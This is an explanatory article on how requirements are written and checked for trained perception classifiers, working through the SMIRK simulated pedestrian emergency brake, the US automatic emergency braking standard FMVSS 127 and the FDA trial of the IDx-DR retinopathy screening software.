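# What can be required of a trained perception classifier: task, error rates, runs of errors, robustness and calibrated confidence

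## Five kinds of requirement for a trained classifier

A perception classifier is a program that takes in sensor data, usually an image, and returns a category, such as pedestrian or no pedestrian, stop sign or speed limit, diseased retina or healthy one. Most are now neural networks, which engineers train on labelled examples instead of writing out rules. Because a wrong answer can lead to a collision or an untreated illness, engineers and regulators want to settle in advance what a classifier must achieve. For ordinary software they would start from a full description of correct behaviour, but none exists for a pedestrian detector, so they use specification properties, which are testable statements that the trained classifier must satisfy. These properties concern five things: the task and the conditions in which it must be done, the rates of misses and false alarms, how errors cluster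 in time, the effect of changes in the input, and how well confidence scores match actual errors.

### A program without a rule for pedestrians

A reviewer can check payroll software by comparing each line of code with the written rule it implements. Perception classifiers are usually built by supervised learning, which produces no such lines to compare. Engineers collect pairs of inputs and correct labels, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and assume that some unknown function f links them. Training then adjusts the parameters of another function, h, to reduce the difference between its outputs and the labels. The trained h is the classifier. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure and notes that a single high-definition video frame is an input of more than six million numbers. The distinction between a pedestrian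 and a lamp post is encoded somewhere in the parameters of h rather than written as a rule in the code.

The examples therefore serve as the specification. This is convenient for common situations, since nobody has to describe what a pedestrian looks like from behind. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, warn that this becomes a problem for rare events such as accidents, because developers still have to show, against concrete requirements, that the system controls the risk.

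Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to write a definition of "pedestrian" while adapting ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, to trained components. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian. This description is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, because it excludes a person in a wheelchair or someone whose head is behind a signpost. Being under eight feet tall is very nearly a necessary condition, but it isn't sufficient, because a dustbin also meets it. The definition also has what they call a grounding problem, because it depends on terms like "leg" and "torso", which nobody can define in pixels either.

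Salay and Czarnecki advise programming whatever engineers can specify completely and training only the rest. Radar, lidar and conventional signal processing can handle "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", but "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs a trained component. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the first requirement can sometimes replace the second, but not when a car can no longer avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which is a person. For the trained part, they recommend the strongest partial specification available, together with requirements on the data.

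### The dispute over formal specification

Formal verification is the mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range, and it cannot begin without the statement. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, asked what the statement could be for a module that tells humans from other objects. Their answer was that "when the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem". Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, made the case at more length. Where a network does a perceptual task that mimics human perception, they argue, a formal specification of that task is "very hard, if not impossible" to write. The system around the network is another matter. For an automatic emergency brake they write

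G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

which means that at all times, if the autonomous vehicle is moving, its distance from any object around it exceeds a safe minimum Δ. The formula contains no reference to images, networks or pedestrians. *VERIFAI* (2019), a software toolkit, follows this advice: it runs the perception component inside a simulated closed loop and checks the behaviour of the whole.

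Seshia and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to this advice. They can derive constraints on the network's inputs from the rule for the vehicle, but these constraints only guide the search for failures and are not a specification of the network. A carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier therefore still has no specification to put in the contract.

Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020), in *CAMUS*, start from the same premise, that no exact characterisation of a pedestrian exists, and draw a different conclusion. Carmakers already train and test on simulated images. A simulator g takes a list of parameters s (how many pedestrians, where they stand, what the weather is) and draws the image g(s). For simulated images, therefore, a definition does exist: a pedestrian is whatever g draws when s contains one. If the proof covers the simulator together with the perception network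 p, the property becomes

for all s in S: Φ(s, p(g(s)))

where S is the set of all parameter settings and Φ could be "p reports every pedestrian listed in s, at the right position".

Their demonstration used black-and-white images of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 pixels to represent the road, with white pixels as obstacles. A small network had to call for a change of direction whenever an obstacle was in the bottom half of the image. The general-purpose solver z3 proved that the network never missed one, taking 0.04 seconds for the smallest images and 434 seconds for the largest. Three other solvers failed to finish the largest within the one-hour limit. By the paper's count, there were 19,650 possible 7×7 images, and the network had trained on 500, so the proof covered inputs it had not seen. But running such a small network on all 19,650 images would take less time than z3 did, and the team had not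 yet encoded a realistic simulator as logic.

Later papers have tried other substitutes for the missing definition. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) use a second network, trained separately to recognise stop signs, and prove statements of the form "if the specification network detects a stop sign, the driving network brakes". They suggest that regulators might one day supply such reference networks. Such a statement does not require the driving network to brake for a sign that the specification network misses, so they advise training the two networks on different data. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) proposes rules in human concepts, for example that an image with "metallic" and "wheels" but no "ears" must be classified as a truck or a car. These rules raise the grounding problem again,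 because another trained model has to decide whether the image contains wheels.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) have made the most progress in the line of work that CAMUS began, in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They replace the camera with a compact image generator, some of whose inputs stand for physical quantities such as lighting. They also built a stronger proof procedure and tested it on an emergency-braking benchmark. On the greyscale version, with an older generator, the procedure resolved every part of the state space by either proving safety or finding a failure, while the best earlier verifier had left 38% unresolved. On the colour version, which nobody had verified before, it resolved over 80% with the new generator. They trained their generator on simulated camera images, and they state that the guarantee holds for a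 real vehicle only as far as the generator is faithful to the real sensor.

Neither side thinks anyone can define a pedestrian in pixels, but they disagree about how much a proof is worth when it relies on a substitute for that definition. The answer depends on the substitute. If no simulated pedestrian uses a wheelchair, for example, the proof does not cover wheelchair users. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, still puts the "specification bottleneck" first among its challenges, with safety requirements scattered across regulations, safety cases, incident reports and people's unspoken expectations. For now, anyone who has to accept or reject a classifier works with partial requirements.

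### One example of each kind

An engineer who commissions a pedestrian detector might write the following.

| Kind of requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Defined task and operating conditions | The detector shall report every person on a marked crossing or within one metre of it, in daylight and under street lighting, in dry weather and in rain. |
| Bounds on misses and false alarms | The detector shall miss at most 2% of pedestrians and raise a false alarm in at most 1% of images without one. |
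| Limits on runs of errors | The detector shall not miss the same pedestrian in nine consecutive images. |
| Robustness to changes in the input | Fog or blur too slight to hide a pedestrian from a human driver shall not change the answer. |
| Calibrated confidence | Of the answers that carry a confidence score of 90%, about 90% shall be right. |

The task description, or functional scope, covers what the classifier must recognise and what it may ignore. The operational design domain lists the conditions of place, weather, light and speed. Without these conditions, an error rate has no fixed meaning. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), an industrial study, practitioners stressed accuracy across day, night and fog and for different types of road user.

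A limit on the average error rate cannot replace a limit on runs of errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The vehicle's tracker, the software that follows an object from one image to the next, loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the same fourteen misses were scattered over a minute of driving, the tracker would not lose the car.

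Robustness covers both natural perturbations, such as rain on the lens, and adversarial perturbations, which are chosen to cause an error. Calibration matters because other software acts on the confidence score. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right only six times in ten, every later calculation that uses the score starts from a wrong number. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argued that if a learned component provides a measure of its uncertainty, designers must carry it through the rest of the system.

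### Misses, false alarms and the decision threshold

Suppose engineers test a detector on 1,000 images, 100 of which contain a pedestrian. A confusion matrix sorts the images by whether they contain a pedestrian and whether the detector reported one.

| | Pedestrian reported | None reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| No pedestrian | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |

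Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of pedestrians that the detector reports (90 of 100, or 90%). Specificity is the share of empty images in which it reports no pedestrian (855 of 900, or 95%). Precision is the share of its reports that are right (90 of 135, or 67%). The false negative rate is one minus recall (10%), and the false positive rate is one minus specificity (5%).

Precision depends on how common pedestrians are. On a quieter road, where 100 images in 10,000 contain one, the same recall and specificity produce 90 correct reports and 495 false ones, so precision drops to 15%. A requirement on precision therefore needs to specify how often the object being detected occurs.

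The network itself does not output "yes" or "no". It outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, and the decision threshold is the score above which the system reports a detection. Engineers can move it without retraining anything. If the matrix above belongs to a threshold of 0.5, two other settings might give this:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Specificity | Precision | All answers right |
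|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 135 | 97% | 85% | 42% | 86.2% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 95% | 67% | 94.5% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 9 | 75% | 99% | 89% | 96.6% |

Overall accuracy, in the last column, is highest at the setting that misses a quarter of the pedestrians. A detector that never reported anyone would still be 90% accurate. Bounding misses alone is also inadequate, because a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image meets the bound. For this reason, Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, which tends to yield systems that pass their acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways. A usable requirement bounds both misses and false alarms at one stated threshold.

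### From the vehicle to the component, and from the requirement to the evidence

Paterson and colleagues describe the steps from a requirement on a whole system, such as "the vehicle shall stop at stop signs", to one on a component, such as "the detector shall find 95% of stop signs". Engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles they could accept, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and estimate how many signs the vehicle will meet in that distance. They also account for the many frames the camera delivers of each sign and the distance the car needs to brake on a bad road. These steps lead to three requirements for the object detector. It must correctly detect a sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, the probability of a false detection must stay below 1% in each frame, and the reported position must be within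 1.2 metres of the true one. Paterson and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration and do not show the arithmetic behind the 95%.

Which errors matter depends on the system that uses the classifier. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph does less harm than reading it as 70 mph, yet each counts as one misclassification in a test report. Seshia's lecture slides, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), show two errors by one network in the simulated emergency brake, one of no concern and the other a real hazard.

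A model can meet a badly chosen requirement, so AMLAS separates two claims. Expert review or simulation supports the claim that the component requirements capture what the system needs. Test results, and in some cases formal proofs, support the claim that the trained model satisfies them. Test results carry sampling error. If a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians, its true recall could lie between about 82% and 95%, so the test does not establish that the detector meets a requirement of 90% recall.

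A single counterexample is enough to show that a detector fails a requirement. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) required that noise too faint for people to see leave a detector's output unchanged. For one street image, they used a measure based on human vision to set the limit at a noise variance of 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, the detector YOLO v4 labelled a sign as a traffic light and reported a car that it had not reported in the clean image. No number of successful tests could have proved that the detector met the requirement, and they note that engineers would need formal verification for that.

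### Performance and robustness as the usual headings

Developers use AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, to build a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in given surroundings. Developers build it in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the requirements stage, Hawkins and colleagues say developers must set at least two types of requirement, performance and robustness. Performance means quantitative measures such as classification accuracy. Robustness means performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble them.

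For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues combine the three component requirements into a single requirement that mean average precision be at least 0.90. This measure summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box sufficiently. For robustness, they require the same minimum across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

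Hu and colleagues adopt four kinds of requirement from earlier work: performance, robustness, reusability and interpretability. They split robustness into invariant and equivariant requirements, making five kinds in all. For example, if a pedestrian in the image moves to the left, the label should stay the same (invariant) and the box around the pedestrian should move by the same amount (equivariant).

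Both groupings are sound, but a team that fills in only these headings can leave out a good deal. AMLAS does treat the task and its conditions, in its first stage, as background to the requirements. Mean average precision summarises many decision thresholds, so it does not show performance at any single one, and a detector can reach 0.90 while missing too many signs at the threshold the car uses. Paterson and colleagues do ask developers to justify that the figure satisfies all three component requirements.

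An error rate does not show whether errors occur in a run. A car that approaches a stop sign at 10 metres per second, with a camera taking 30 frames per second, records 240 frames over the last 80 metres, and the 95% requirement permits 12 misses. These are harmless if scattered, but if they are consecutive, a tracker that drops an object after nine misses in a row will lose the sign. Calibration is treated separately from performance here, although engineers measure both on a test set. The examples of performance that Hawkins and colleagues give are classification accuracy and mean squared error, and a classifier can have high accuracy even when its confidence scores are badly wrong.

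## A simulated emergency brake for pedestrians

SMIRK is an emergency brake for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. RISE, a Swedish state research institute, and several engineering firms built it so they could publish a system in full, including its requirements, images, code, test results and safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and warns against ever using it in a real vehicle. Because everything is public, outsiders can check each result against the requirement it is meant to meet, and some results do not match their requirements.

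Borg and colleagues took most of their requirements from an earlier study of a self-driving car that approaches a pedestrian crossing.

### Fifty metres, fifty centimetres and one frame in five

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, began with a rule for the whole vehicle, that it shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They then limited the operational design domain to UK roads in daylight and variable weather, with pedestrians crossing only at the crossing. Anyone within one metre of the crossing counts as about to cross. A camera sends 30 images per second to a neural network, which draws a rectangle (a bounding box) around each pedestrian it finds.

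This network has three numerical requirements. It must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away from it. It must estimate each pedestrian's position to within 50 cm. In a sequence of images, it should not miss any pedestrian in more than one frame out of five.

Gauerhof and colleagues get the 50 metres from an estimate of the car's stopping distance. They assume that the car travels at 60 km/h and loses about 20 km/h per second when it brakes comfortably on a damp road. Steady braking at that rate would stop it in three seconds and 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in those three seconds without slowing down. This possible error makes the requirement stricter, and the extra 25 metres could allow for any delay before the brakes act.

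The other two figures have less support. Gauerhof and colleagues judged, without a calculation, that an error of 50 cm leaves enough margin. They justify the frame rule by the design of the rest of the car. Limited computing power may cause the network to miss an object in some frames, but the component that receives its output ignores changes that last a single frame.

They then compared JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, with the requirements they had set for the training data. JAAD fell short in many ways. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe, so some British types of crossing were missing. Nobody in them ran or had a visible disability, and there was no fog. Most of the pedestrians were much closer to the camera than 50 metres.

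The network they trained on these videos did much worse on distant pedestrians. They measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false alarm levels. The rate was 8% for unobstructed pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, who are usually further away. They could not test the frame rule because they had no software to follow each pedestrian through the network's output.

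### An empty country road in sunshine

SMIRK has a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a detector, a small version of the widely used YOLOv5 network. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data. A few programmed rules then reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes all these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

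Borg and colleagues deliberately chose an operational design domain close to ideal:

- a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, through open green fields;
- a top speed of 70 km/h and no other traffic;
- at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h;
- clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, and clean sensors.

SMIRK's scope excludes night, rain, groups of people, cyclists and parked cars. It also excludes people sitting or lying on the road, because the requirements cover only upright poses. Failing to detect someone who has fallen in front of the car therefore doesn't count as a miss. Deliberate attacks on the camera image are outside the scope too, since ISO 21448, the safety standard the team followed, excludes them.

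The simulator narrows the task further. Its catalogue offered eight human figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Every other object the team used was a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their evidence on false alarms, because a simulated roadside contains only the objects someone has put there. On a real country road the detector would also encounter deer, gateposts and scarecrows.

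### What the detector must achieve

A hazard analysis found that SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or might brake for something that isn't one, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier for the driver to control, since the driver can still brake but has no chance to intervene in ghost braking. This helps explain why the limit on false positives given below is much tighter than the limit on misses.

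| Property | Requirement | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 93% accuracy within 80 m | An example in the AMLAS guidance |
| Misses | At most 7% within 50 m | An earlier study of detector monitoring |
| False positives | At most 0.1 per 100 images within 80 m | The same study |
| Runs of misses | In 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian within 80 m missed more than once | Gauerhof and colleagues, adapted |
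| Position | Within 50 cm of the true position, up to 80 m | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Speed | At least 10 images per second | Faster processing would hardly shorten the braking distance |

The distances are consistent with the vehicle's speed. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so a standing pedestrian comes within the radar's four-second limit at about 80 metres. The percentages are less well justified. Borg and colleagues tried the 93% figure in a feasibility study and found that the braking worked, but none of the percentages was derived from a number of accidents judged acceptable.

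The window rule also covers a longer time in SMIRK than in the project it came from. Gauerhof and colleagues had 30 images per second, so five images cover a sixth of a second. SMIRK has 10 per second, so five images cover half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres. The rule's original justification does not easily apply to SMIRK either, because it relied on a later component that ignores single-frame changes. In the steps that Borg and colleagues describe, SMIRK decides on the latest image.

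The last four requirements concern robustness. For people within 50 metres, the detector must perform as required in every situation within the operational design domain and identify pedestrians regardless of their upright pose, size and appearance. None of the four sets a numerical target. The team tested them by scoring the detector separately on subsets of the data, such as running pedestrians, women and children.

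### When a box counts as a detection

To score the detector, engineers have to decide how closely a predicted box must fit the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. If the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. If it is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 2,000 and cover 6,000, so the overlap is 0.33. SMIRK's team set the minimum overlap at 0.5, so the first prediction is a true positive and the second a false positive, even though half the person is inside the box. The same error in pixels reduces the overlap more when the figure is smaller. For a distant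 child 8 pixels wide, a sideways error of 3 pixels is enough to make the prediction a false positive.

Some of these false positives would do no harm on the road. Borg and colleagues show two boxes with overlaps of 0.3 and 0.4, each drawn around part or all of a real pedestrian, and point out that braking would be right in both cases. Newcomers to the project struggled with the idea that a detected pedestrian could be a false positive, and Borg and colleagues recommend training staff in the definitions. They use "false positive" only for the detector's boxes and "ghost braking" for what the car does.

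Boxes also make the false positive rate uninformative, because its denominator is the number of negative cases. For a classifier that gives a single yes or no per image, these are the images without a pedestrian. For a detector that can draw a box anywhere, every rectangle that contains no pedestrian would count as a negative case. An image of 752 by 480 pixels, the size SMIRK uses, has about 33 billion possible rectangles, so even a terrible detector would have a false positive rate of practically zero. SMIRK's requirement therefore limits the number of false positives per image.

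That measure depends on the choice of test images. In the final test, 97% of the images contained a pedestrian, so the detector had little opportunity to mistake something else for one. Within 80 metres, it produced 330 false positives in 158,066 images, or 0.21%. Borg and colleagues describe these as roughly half pyramids and half children, but by their own slice counts, only about two dozen can be pedestrians of any kind. The other 306 or so must have come from the 5,880 images without a pedestrian, a rate of about 5%. On a road where the radar mostly picks up objects other than people, the same detector would have a false positive rate far above 0.21%.

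### Rejecting unfamiliar input

Even at 0.21%, the detector exceeded the limit of 0.1%. The team had set the detector's decision threshold to 0.448 to meet the limit on the development data, but the shapes in the final test were new to it. They had expected a problem like this and had added the second network, which they call a safety cage.

This network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image to about a thirtieth of its size and then rebuilds it. Because it learned to do this only on the training images, it rebuilds similar images well and others badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it.

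The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone in the road hardly changed the total error. They therefore cropped the image to the area around the detected object and stretched it to a standard shape. The check was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

Engineers who had not worked on the detector ran the final test on 208,884 images that the developers had never used. The table gives the four requirements on rates, with limits taken from the paper's requirements section.

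| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image windows with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Within 80 metres, the check reduced false positives from 330 to 23 and rejected every cube and pyramid. It also raised misses from 210 to 2,972, adding nine misses for every false positive removed. All 2,762 additional misses involved pedestrians less than 50 metres away, where the car has the least time to react.

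Whether this trade-off is a good one depends on the driver. The hazard analysis treats a missed pedestrian as controllable because the driver can brake, and when SMIRK rejects an object, it leaves the decision to the driver. But an emergency brake is most useful when the driver is not looking at the road, and a driver who is not looking will not brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses.

The first row of the table needs a correction. The requirement is an "accuracy" of 93%. The team calculated accuracy by dividing correct detections by all images, including the 5,880 without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. For images with a pedestrian, recall was 99.9% without the check and 98.0% with it. The detector passes either way, but two teams could calculate different numbers from the same requirement and both believe they had followed it.

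### Children, people at the image edge and a construction worker

Borg and colleagues used different human figures for training and for the final test. They trained the detector and the autoencoder on a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in a business suit. The final test used a woman in business clothes, the child and the construction worker. This is a stricter test than one that reuses the training figures. It also means that 200,000 images contain only three people, so they cover distances and walking directions far more thoroughly than human appearance.

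Borg and colleagues identified children as the most troublesome slice. With the check in place, the detector missed the child in 4,329 images, but in 4,035 of these the child was more than 80 metres away, where it occupies only a few pixels and the requirements no longer apply. Within 80 metres, the detector missed the child in 294 of 50,696 images, or 0.6%. The team concludes that the performance requirements hold even for this slice.

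Their results for the other figures contain a larger problem, which they do not discuss.

| Figure | Misses, detector alone | Misses with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The paper labels the last row "males", but the construction worker is the only man in this part of the data. He accounts for 92% of the misses that the check added. Of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres, 249 involved the child and at most 87 the woman, so at least 2,591 involved him. All three pedestrians went through the same scenarios, so each appears in about 29,000 images at that distance. His miss rate within 50 metres was therefore about 9%, which is above the 7% limit, although the overall miss rate of 3.2% is well below it.

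A likely reason is that the autoencoder was trained only on casual and business clothes, so it treated work clothing as unfamiliar. The team had designed it to flag anything missing from the training data, and that applied to road workers as well as pyramids. Yet the robustness requirements call for detecting people regardless of appearance, and road workers are not a rare case for an emergency brake.

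The slice for occluded pedestrians contains only people whose box touches the edge of the image because they are entering or leaving the camera's view, not people standing behind parked cars. The detector missed the pedestrian in 165 of 1,031 such images (16%) on its own and in 226 (22%) with the check. Borg and colleagues record this as a known weakness. Without the check, the total number of misses within 50 metres was also 165, which suggests that the detector's only trouble at close range was with people partly out of view.

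A limit on the average rate allows all of this. If the 7% limit had applied to each slice separately, the version with the check would have failed on the construction worker and on people at the edge of the image.

### One window rule, two limits

The paper gives two different limits for runs of misses. Under the requirement, no pedestrian may be missed in more than one image in 99% of five-image sequences, so 1% of the sequences may contain two or more misses. The results tables give the limit as 3%. SMIRK with the check scored 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues report that the requirement is satisfied. The journal version of the paper contains the same two limits and does not explain the difference.

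SMIRK does not meet its requirements as written, with or without the check, although the paper concludes that it meets them all. The detector alone stays within the 1% limit but produces too many false positives. With the check, it stays within the limit on false positives but has too many windows with repeated misses.

A typing error may be the cause, and the team may have intended 3% all along. But the earlier tests, on the developers' own test data, could not have revealed the problem, because the rate with the check was 0.24%, well below both limits. It rose almost tenfold when the figures in the simulation changed.

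The window counts also show that the misses clustered. With the check, 3,499 windows contained two or more misses. Each image belongs to at most five windows, so at least 1,400 of the 2,972 misses (3,499 × 2 / 5) had another miss within four images. If misses had occurred independently at a rate of 2%, about 0.4% of windows would have contained two or more, a sixth of the share in the test.

The policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" may contribute to this. After the check rejects an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, whatever later images contain. The team adopted this policy because only one object can appear in each scenario. It is sensible for a pyramid, but if the check wrongly rejects a pedestrian once, SMIRK misses that pedestrian for the rest of the approach. Under a five-image rule, this counts the same as two misses in a row.

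### Braking tests

The team also tested the complete system. They described each encounter by six features, such as the pedestrian's starting position, the pedestrian's speed and the car's speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. They chose 25 that together cover every pair of values at least once. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 metres per second to about 3 before the collision.

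In 13 further tests with simple shapes, SMIRK never braked. The team repeated all 38 tests with random changes of up to 10% in the numbers and reported the same success.

Four of the 25 scenarios involved the construction worker, and SMIRK stopped in time in each. The misses in the image test did not lead to a collision in these scenarios, and a few missed images need not matter if the car brakes on the next one. However, the tests are too few to rule out such collisions. A brake that failed to react in one approach out of 50 would still have more than a one-in-three chance of reacting in all 50 pedestrian tests, counting both the originals and the repeats.

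### The American rule for the whole car

A regulator can leave the detector out of the requirements. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did this in May 2024 with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. The braking requirement starts at 6.2 mph, according to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*.

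These requirements are of the same kind as SMIRK's top-level rule that the car shall brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. They set no thresholds for the detector's recall, box overlap or false positives per image. A carmaker may use any combination of cameras, radar and software, and the regulator can test the finished car without access to its network. SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h is close to the 45 mph (72 km/h) limit for pedestrian braking, but SMIRK could not comply because it is designed only for daylight.

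The weakness of this approach is that it tests a car only in situations the regulator has thought of. The details of each test also become part of the specification, and they can contain mistakes. When NHTSA amended the standard in November 2024, it corrected an error in the test in which a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction, as the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) explains. Passing such tests also doesn't show how often the detector misses people dressed differently from the test figure, which is the kind of gap that SMIRK's slices exposed.

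Carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. Their trade association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026), president of the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the extension an unnecessary delay that puts road users at risk. In early December 2026 the extension was still a proposal, and the 2029 deadline remained in force.

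## Screening for diabetic eye disease without a doctor

Unlike the road safety regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines a classifier's own error rates. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic software in any field of medicine that works without a clinician checking the image or the result. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that causes more than 24,000 people in the United States to lose some of their vision each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes, and the software gives an answer within seconds.

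Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, DEN180001. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. The system's maker, IDx, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design.

### Which patients, which disease, which camera

Under the FDA's intended-use statement, health care providers may use IDx-DR to detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. They may use it only with the Topcon NW400, a camera that photographs the retina.

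Eye specialists grade retinopathy on a severity scale named after the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), on which level 10 is a healthy retina and level 20 is mild disease. A patient counts as positive ("more than mild") at level 35 or above, or with swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema), in at least one eye. The boundary follows medical practice, because specialists re-examine people below it once a year and consider people above it for treatment. The software has since been renamed, but Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore* still lists level 35 as the threshold and 22 as the minimum age.

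Other eye diseases are outside IDx-DR's scope. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR returned a negative result for six of them. These six results don't count as misses, just as failing to detect a person lying on the road doesn't count as a miss for SMIRK. The FDA addresses this with a label warning that the software doesn't screen for glaucoma and that people with diabetes should be checked for it separately.

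IDx-DR can also return no diagnosis. A separate algorithm first checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view of the four photographs, two per eye. If they are too poor, the operator retakes them, with up to three attempts in all. If all three fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and has three more attempts. If these fail too, the output is "insufficient quality". According to the label, the doctor should then retest the patient at once or refer them to a specialist, because a cloudy lens or serious retinopathy may have caused the bad images.

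### A target of 85% and a floor of 75%

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care sites between January and July 2017. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. After each test, a professional photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes with a different camera and scanned the retinas to measure their thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these pictures by majority vote without seeing the software's results. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to it until the trial ended.

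The trial had targets and minimums for sensitivity and specificity, all fixed in advance. The targets were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, which the FDA summary attributes to expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. Neither document derives them from a number of missed patients that anyone judged acceptable. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, with at most a 2.5% chance of doing so wrongly in each case. In practice, the lower end of each 95% confidence interval had to be above the minimum.

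| | Target | Floor to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

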